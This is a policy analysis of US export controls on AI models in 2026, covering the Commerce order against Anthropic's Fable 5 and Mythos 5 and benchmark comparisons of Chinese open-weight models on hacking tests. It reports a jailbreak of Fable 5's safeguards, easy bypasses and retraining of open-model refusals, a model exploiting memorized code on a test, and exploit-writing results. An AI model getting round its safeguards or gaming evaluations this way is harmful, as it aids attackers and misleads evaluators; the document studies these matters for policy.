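The company could easily show that the Chinese model was available-in-fact in Brazil by submitting the download page and license, together with statements from Brazilian firms already running the model. To show that the model came from a non-US source, the company would have to identify the developer and explain how far the model was based on American technology. BIS might ask which chips the developer used to train the model and whether the training data included an American model's outputs.

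The requirement of sufficient quantity is harder to apply to a file than to a machine. BIS suggests evidence such as factory capacity, inventories and monthly production rates, but none of these limits how many people can copy a model's weights. Running a large model does take a lot of computing power, so officials might ask whether its users had enough chips. If the claim concerned China instead of Brazil, they would compare the supply with the needs of China's military.

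The company could give BIS the Chinese model to test, along with independent comparisons of the two models. But under the definition of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies for the American one, and here the list would specify 10²⁶ training operations. A Chinese model that matched the American one but was trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations would not meet the definition. BIS might decide that this result was absurd, but the company could not count on that.

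For sales to Brazil, the company could also make a more modest request, for faster licensing. Part 768 allows this for exports to countries outside its list of controlled countries if a product of "similar quality" is available there without effective restrictions. That definition does not mention the characteristics on the control list, and the company would not have to prove sufficient quantity. BIS is supposed to evaluate such a request within 30 days. As of June 2026, BIS's list of items eligible for faster licensing was empty.

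#### What would happen if it won?

If the company had contested only the refusal, it might still not have gotten its license, because a single license for model weights could be enough to defeat the control. BIS warned in the AI Diffusion Rule that once someone had diverted a set of weights, stopping its spread around the world would be difficult. Unlike a license for three etching machines, which provides only three machines, a license for one copy of a model could end up supplying everyone. The company might therefore do better to challenge the whole control.

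If that broader challenge succeeded, BIS would lift the national security control for Brazil and any other countries covered by the finding. BIS would also have to lift the control for similar models that were no more advanced, including those of the company's American competitors. Those competitors would benefit without having paid for the tests or the lawyers, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to file.

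The company might still need a license for foreign policy reasons, and the President might try to use the override. If the company released a better model while waiting for the decision, it would need to find a new foreign equivalent and file again.

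## How have foreign open models been cited against restricting US frontier models?

Opponents of AI controls have cited foreign open-weight models against limits both on publishing American model weights and on foreign access to American models whose weights stay private. The US government has debated limits on publishing weights but has not adopted any. It did restrict foreign access in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two most advanced models. Anthropic and more than a hundred security experts objected that other models, including a Chinese one, could already do what had alarmed officials. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, but no public document or official statement gives foreign models as a reason.

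### Limits on publishing American weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised the White House not to restrict open weights for the time being and recommended that the government collect evidence of danger and prepare to act on it. The agency asked how much harm an open model would add beyond what was already possible with closed models and other existing technology. This risk argument did not depend on foreign models. Meta had released its largest Llama model a week earlier, so a limit on American developers would have covered many of the best open models.

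In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an essay published soon afterward, argues that releasing another open model may add little risk if comparable ones already exist. It adds that China's government may already have powerful closed models, while small groups rely more on models that are free to download. A new American open model might therefore be of no additional use to Beijing but help a criminal gang considerably, unless the gang could already download a similar model from DeepSeek.

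The essay generally opposes export controls on open models, but it argues that only vetted researchers should be able to use a model that could help design biological weapons. Others saw R1 as a reason for tighter restrictions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban all exports of AI models to China and all imports of them from China, including open-source models.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to encourage American open models because they could become global standards in business and research, but it left developers to decide whether to publish their models. The administration was concerned that if Americans did not supply open models, foreign companies and universities would build on someone else's. Unlike the futility argument, this is a reason not to restrict American weights even if they are better than any Chinese ones. The same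 plan called for denying advanced AI chips to adversaries, so the administration did not apply this reasoning to hardware.

The argument became stronger in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already all over the world. He concludes that trying to keep them from China would deny Chinese laboratories little, while making safety research and cheap defensive tools harder to get. He also expects a ban to protect a few large US companies from competition.

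Stout was answering Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in this question. Ball's point is still compatible with the foreign availability argument. If free models do reduce investment, Chinese ones will reduce it even if Washington limits American weights, so a limit would not help. In the statements Stout quotes, White House and Treasury officials responded to K3 with threats of sanctions and an accusation that Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model, but did not propose limits on American open weights.

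### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

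Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Officials who learned of this asked Anthropic to act. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours."

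At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs a license for a named item or transaction. Anthropic needed a license to provide either model to any foreign country, or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so that night it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

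Lutnick relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). His other ground was a rule on items that could reach foreign military intelligence services. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process in section 4817, which includes considering foreign development of the technology. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether similar abilities existed in "other publicly available models, including open weight models." In effect, they were asking for an availability assessment, though not one limited to foreign models.

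It was also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

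The formal procedure for foreign availability claims did not apply to these controls. It would have been little use to Anthropic anyway, because it can take five months and the controls lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic and its supporters instead made the foreign availability argument in public.

### What the security experts claimed

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter, published on Sunday, June 14, in which experts asked the administration to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to press reports. Signers included Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, and executives and researchers from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia.

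According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the experts wrote that people could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or Chinese models like Kimi 2.7 to reproduce the ability that Amazon had flagged. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes their description of China's models as "only months behind the best American models" and their view that China's government likely had private abilities beyond those of the public models.

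Only the claim about Kimi was that a comparable foreign product existed. If Chinese models were months behind, they did not yet match the best American ones. The experts cited that gap to argue that American defenders urgently needed the best tools while the lead lasted. Their suspicion about secret Chinese models may be right, but outsiders cannot check it. If it is right, it weakens the case for keeping Fable from China's military, but it does not show that criminals had anything similar.

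The experts also wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks." That is hard to reconcile with Stamos's statement to Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn the kind of demonstration Amazon had obtained into a fully autonomous attack. By his account, other models could match what Fable had done for Amazon, but no foreign model could match Mythos 5. The availability argument was therefore good for Fable but poor for Mythos 5, the other controlled model.

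Anthropic made a similar claim about the Amazon findings and later supported it with tests. In its June 12 statement, it named only one substitute, the American model GPT-5.5. On June 30 it reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Kimi was the only foreign model among the eight.

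That result matters more to the foreign availability argument than the other seven. Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter about GPT-5.5, and in late June OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce had no such power over Moonshot. If only American models had matched Fable, Commerce could have answered that it would control those models too.

Still, a test of what Amazon had obtained could not show what else the bypass might unlock. Sacks described it as a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and he thought it hard to call that anything but serious. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If Sacks was right, Kimi should be compared with Mythos 5, and it would be the weaker model.

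Most of the public evidence favors Anthropic on this point, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company reported that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Moussouris, who had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, described them as prompts for defensive security work and not as mass exploitation of the model. The government did not publish its own evidence.

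### Z.ai's reply

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, used the order to advertise its next model. On June 13 its founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 in a post that called the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" deeply regrettable. He promised "radical openness" and wrote that frontier intelligence should not be a privilege that a few could revoke at any moment. He timed the release for 5:21, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026).

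On June 13, customers could use GLM-5.2 only through Z.ai's coding subscriptions, which a Chinese company can cut off just as an American one can. Z.ai released the weights on June 16, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026). It used the MIT License, which allows nearly any use, and advertised "no regional limits" on the model's page, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*. From then on, anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run the model regardless of what the US or Chinese government decided.

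The order cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because nobody trains such a model overnight. It may have affected the release date and clearly affected the advertising. Z.ai published no test results with the announcement, so on June 13 nobody outside the company could tell how close the model came to Fable 5.

The Context saw the advertising as the more important development. Buyers had previously chosen open weights because they were cheap and easy to adapt, and now they also chose them because nobody could take them away. But a buyer had to pay for the computers and handle the maintenance, legal compliance and safety work that Anthropic would otherwise have done. For a small company, that might not be worth it even after an 18-day shutdown.

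### Does denial speed the adoption of Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that restricting US frontier models loses Washington customers and influence without preserving its lead. When Washington shows that it can end access overnight, they argue, foreign governments and companies learn that depending on American AI is a risk and look for alternatives. Chinese open models are the easiest to get.

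This argument holds even if the Chinese model is worse than the American one. Suppose a Brazilian hospital group builds its records system on Fable 5, loses access for 18 days and switches to a somewhat weaker Chinese model that it runs on its own computers. The weaker model might not be good enough to meet the legal test for foreign availability, but the American company has still lost the customer. The argument also applies to countries that nobody in Washington sees as a threat, which make up most of the market.

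Graylin and Rosenwasser support it with examples from the weeks after the order. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day after Z.ai's announcement. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these announcements and Z.ai's as responses to American policy.

The examples show that foreign buyers and developers wanted independence, but they are weaker evidence that the order made them want it. Rio's developers, like Z.ai's, must have started work before June 12. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growing use of Chinese models since late 2024, but most of that growth came before the order. Sakana's slogan is better evidence, because a company advertises what it thinks customers care about. But Sakana is Japanese, so a customer who left Anthropic for Sakana would not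 obviously have helped China.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers reacted to the order by calling Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. These complaints don't show that anyone changed suppliers.

An export control can work at first and still help create the foreign supply that later makes it ineffective. China's AI models came closer to American ones over three years of tightening US chip controls, and Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the controls sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods. But the gap might have narrowed anyway, or narrowed faster if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Stout cites stronger evidence from a study by Ernest Liu and three colleagues of a 2007 US rule on exports to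 China. The study found that the rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also led the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies.

Some of the harm came from how suddenly the administration acted. Ball, the former White House adviser, criticized its willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use," according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). He thought the order showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the administration's own program to promote exports of American AI. A published rule with a few months' notice would have given foreign customers less reason to leave. Graylin and Rosenwasser would rather keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. But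 they accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its guardrails failed, and that export controls in such a case "could be justifiable."

### The case for controls

The administration's best argument was that it needed a short delay. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Chinese competition does little to weaken this argument. Even if China was "only months behind," as the experts claimed, a three-week control would still give the government three weeks to prepare before a Chinese model matched Mythos 5.

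Stamos answered that defenders needed those weeks too. He told Axios that Chinese hackers were finding and stockpiling software flaws, and that Americans were in a race to fix them. Because Anthropic had to shut off everyone, the order took Mythos 5 away from the companies using it to fix such flaws. This seems the stronger objection to the order as Lutnick first wrote it. The objection became much weaker on June 26, when he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again.

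Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, defends controls more generally. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, as Anthropic wanted, or it can control any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, since "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." A government that waits for proof that a model is new and dangerous may act too late. Judging what a model adds also requires up-to-date knowledge of every serious competitor in the world, which Hoefer doubts the agencies have.

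But a rule that doesn't account for what is already available would cover nearly every advanced model, since nearly all of them can do something dangerous. It could also keep a control in place long after anyone could download an equivalent model from China. Officials can act before they are certain and still check later whether the control has any effect. Those who make the delay argument need such a check too, because they assume that the American lead will run out.

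Analysts who favor export controls have often focused more on other points in the supply chain. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, defended export controls in Senate testimony one day before Lutnick's letter, arguing that they are important to American advantages over China (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints."

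The Anthropic order did use a chokepoint, because the company still held the weights and could shut off every user within hours. Commerce could not have done the same if Anthropic had published the model's weights. Stout opposes export controls on models and would leave stopping misuse to the companies that sell access, which he thinks are in the best position to do it because they can see who is asking for what. Neither approach can stop anyone from running a Chinese model at home, so both work only if the American model has abilities that the Chinese one lacks.

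### Did foreign models influence the government?

In its public explanations, the government treated China as a possible user of Anthropic's models and never as a source of substitutes for them. Lutnick wrote on June 12 that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also obtained the letter, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

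Officials may have had a more specific worry, that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported this suspicion based on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks about the bypass and the controls. If the suspicion was correct, the group apparently thought Mythos was worth the trouble of getting, despite the Chinese models already available.

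Lutnick cited safeguards as his reason for lifting the controls. In a June 26 letter, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for selected users of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He kept the controls on Fable 5, the weaker model. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

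Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it made Fable worse at ordinary programming because it blocked more harmless requests than before. This is some evidence that foreign models did not decide the matter. If officials had accepted that Kimi made the control pointless, they would have had no reason to want the same ability blocked in Fable.

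A smaller influence is still possible. Anthropic spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials, and it may have shown them its results for Kimi. An official judging "diversion risks" could reasonably have asked what a Chinese spy agency would gain from Fable that it could not get from a Chinese model. But nobody in the government has said publicly that this happened.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified before a House committee on July 14. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), covers fines, staffing and tariffs and mentions neither the Anthropic controls nor foreign models. Under questioning, he said the decision on the controls rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," according to S&P Global (2026). He added that Commerce had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have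 to. He also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," which suggests he did not consider the controls futile.

Industry may still take into account what other tools are available. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a jailbreak is. One criterion in its proposal is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak scores low on it if widely available models can already do the same thing. A Chinese open model would count as one of those tools. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on that criterion, but the proposal would not oblige Commerce to follow the score.

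## Are foreign open models comparable to the restricted US models?

By mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models were close to the restricted US models in general ability but much further behind at breaking into computers, the ability that had worried officials. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, no open-weight model came near them at writing working attacks. According to Z.ai's own figures, its GLM-5.3 closed more than half of that gap in August. Quantity is less of a problem than quality, because anyone can copy a model file for almost nothing, though running a large model for many users takes many expensive chips.

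### The same models on three tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines difficult tests of knowledge, science and computer use into one general index. On June 17, 2026, five days after the order, Fable 5 scored 60 on this index and GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, scored 51 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). An official who looked only at this index could reasonably have called the two models comparable.

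The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write a program that exploits the flaw as powerfully as possible. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to Z.ai's own results, reported in The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026). Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards.

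In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Test | Restricted US model | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis general index | 60 (Fable 5) | 51 | — |
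| ExploitBench | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CyberGym | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | — | 84.5% |

The best Chinese open model was somewhat worse, far worse, or slightly better than the restricted US model, depending on the test and the month. The legal definition of comparable quality includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. Lutnick said he was worried about foreign military intelligence services, and ExploitBench comes closer than a general index to measuring what such a service would want.

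CyberGym is also relevant, but its results are harder to trust because a model may have seen the flawed software in training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes removing the software's version history and blocking most websites so that the model could not look up answers, but the model could still remember them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a related test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorized code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization may have raised both scores on CyberGym. Even so, that possibility makes a lead of less than one percentage point nearly meaningless.

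### What government testers measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and published them in July. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own rented servers, so Z.ai could not affect the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with three US models, including Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. These are some of the scores, in percent:

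| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

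The four models score about the same on the mathematics and science tests, partly because they all answer nearly every question correctly. A company that wants help with calculations could choose any of them. The models differ more on long programming and hacking tasks. On ExploitBench, the test closest to the ability the June order concerned, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2.

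CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on its tasks. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests more broadly and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It cautions that some private testers may have run the open models through outside companies that served them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

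When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But ExploitBench gives credit for partial exploits, which are of little use to a spy agency, and Kimi K3 did not achieve full control, the ability to run any code, for any of the 41 flaws. The best US models did so for 20 of them on average.

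The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to attack. The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models finished it in six and seven.

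An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If Kimi K3 had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, twelve independent attempts would give it about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, roughly the best US model's single-attempt success rate. But ten attempts are too few to establish Kimi K3's real success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attempts. More attempts also don't help with a task the model can't do at all, which may be the case for full control on ExploitBench.

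### How many months behind?

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two release dates. By yaroslavvb's calculation, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index that combines many tests. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or eight points, from January to May 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but the margins of error overlapped, so any single comparison is rough. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. Alibaba sold access to Qwen 3.6 Plus without releasing its weights, but a closed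 Chinese model can still count as a foreign substitute under the legal procedure.

CAISI estimates a longer lag in general ability. In April it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the scale in CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, a model 400 points better should solve about 91% of them.

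CAISI's results on hacking agree fairly well with those of Britain's AISI, even though CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June controls and the administration likes to emphasize America's lead. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the same four-month lag on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and a lag of just under seven months on simulated networks. Each model had five attempts at each short task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on "The Last Ones" than a US model released seven months earlier.

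| Tester and date | What it measured | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
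| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the row does not show that open models were falling further behind over the summer. AISI's own earlier measurements are a better guide to the trend. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

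A lag in months can also hide how large the gap is. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the general index and about four months behind on short hacking tasks. It scored fairly close to Fable 5 on the index, but less than a third as high as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. The lag measures only how long ago US developers were at GLM-5.2's level, so it leaves out the size of their advances since then, which had been unusually large in hacking since April. For this reason, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

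The lag in months still suggests how long an export control can deny foreigners an ability. If open models stay about six months behind at hacking, a control on a new US model could keep its hacking abilities from most foreign buyers for about that long. The gap in scores is a better guide to how much ability the control would deny them during that time.

### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

Two months after AISI's warning, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had the kind of ability that had made Mythos Preview unusual. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models were strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and let only selected defenders use it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights about two weeks later.

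Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit if governments came to see Chinese models as dangerous, but the ExploitBench results support Anthropic's comparison. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's figures do not seem badly inflated, since its 24.4% for GLM-5.2 was close to the 21.4% and 24% that government testers got. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

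Other results are less favorable to GLM-5.3. If Epoch counted the 6-to-7-month lag it reported from the model's release, GLM-5.3 was at the level of the best closed models available in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a network and recover when something failed. It completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but Pogorelec notes that the company had begun to see similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

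These differences probably reflect the tasks. ExploitBench gives a model one known flaw to work on, while Irregular's scenarios require it to carry out a long plan. A model could be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at the first task and much worse at the second. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, so its release did not show that controlling Mythos 5 would be pointless.

However, an attacker does not always need the best model. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code may be able to work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 may already be good enough for attacking people whose browsers are slightly out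 of date, and a better US model would add less than the test scores suggest.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers are willing to use free tools, but an open-source agent can run on many models, and the finding does not establish how much a Chinese model contributed.

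### Comparing what users can actually get

Most of these tests measure what a model could do without its developer's external safeguards. CAISI turned off the systems that block dangerous requests to the US models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of Fable 5 would have used it with those safeguards on.

Open-weight models are much less protected against misuse. GLM-5.2 usually refused when CAISI asked for help with openly malicious purposes, but it never refused to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing, so stronger built-in safeguards might not last.

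A criminal choosing between an ordinary Fable 5 account and a private copy of GLM-5.3 might therefore do better with GLM-5.3, even though Fable's underlying model is stronger. If Fable's safeguards hold, keeping it from foreigners does little to prevent attacks once GLM-5.3 is available. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, as officials thought Amazon's researchers had, the control denies attackers a stronger model than the one they can download from Z.ai.

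The Chinese models seem to compare better with US models on defensive and commercial work. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding bugs, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and office tasks that had earned Anthropic most of its revenue. A foreign software company that lost access to Fable 5 could therefore replace much of what it had been paying for.

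Under the legal definition, a claim that GLM-5.2 was comparable to Mythos 5 in June would almost certainly have failed, because the US model was so much better at hacking, the capability the control was meant to restrict. A claim based on GLM-5.3 would have been stronger by September, but Commerce could still have pointed to the gap on ExploitBench. Commerce would have had more trouble defending a control on a model no better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The case for Fable 5 would have depended mostly on whether its safeguards worked, a question that ordinarily doesn't arise when comparing two machines or two ciphers.

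### Plenty of copies, fewer chips

Sufficient quantity is easy to show for the model file. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have 743 billion parameters, the numbers that make up their weights, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. In the compact format CAISI used, each parameter takes one byte, so the file is about 743 gigabytes. A university with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in under two hours and give copies to anyone.

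Running the model is harder. For reasonable speed, the whole file has to fit into the memory of specialized AI chips. CAISI used Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than five of them. The chips also need room for the text the model is working on, so a user would want a server with eight. A laptop or an ordinary office computer has far too little memory. Nvidia's *Kimi K3* lists the company's newer Blackwell chips as the supported hardware for that model.

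One server may be enough for a small team of hackers but not for a large company. Suppose a server with eight chips could handle 200 programmers at once. A company with 20,000 programmers would need 100 servers, or 800 chips, for all of them to use the model at the same time. The company could get the weights from Z.ai in an afternoon, but it would still need the chips. A country that is short of chips might therefore have a comparable model but be unable to offer it to most of its businesses.

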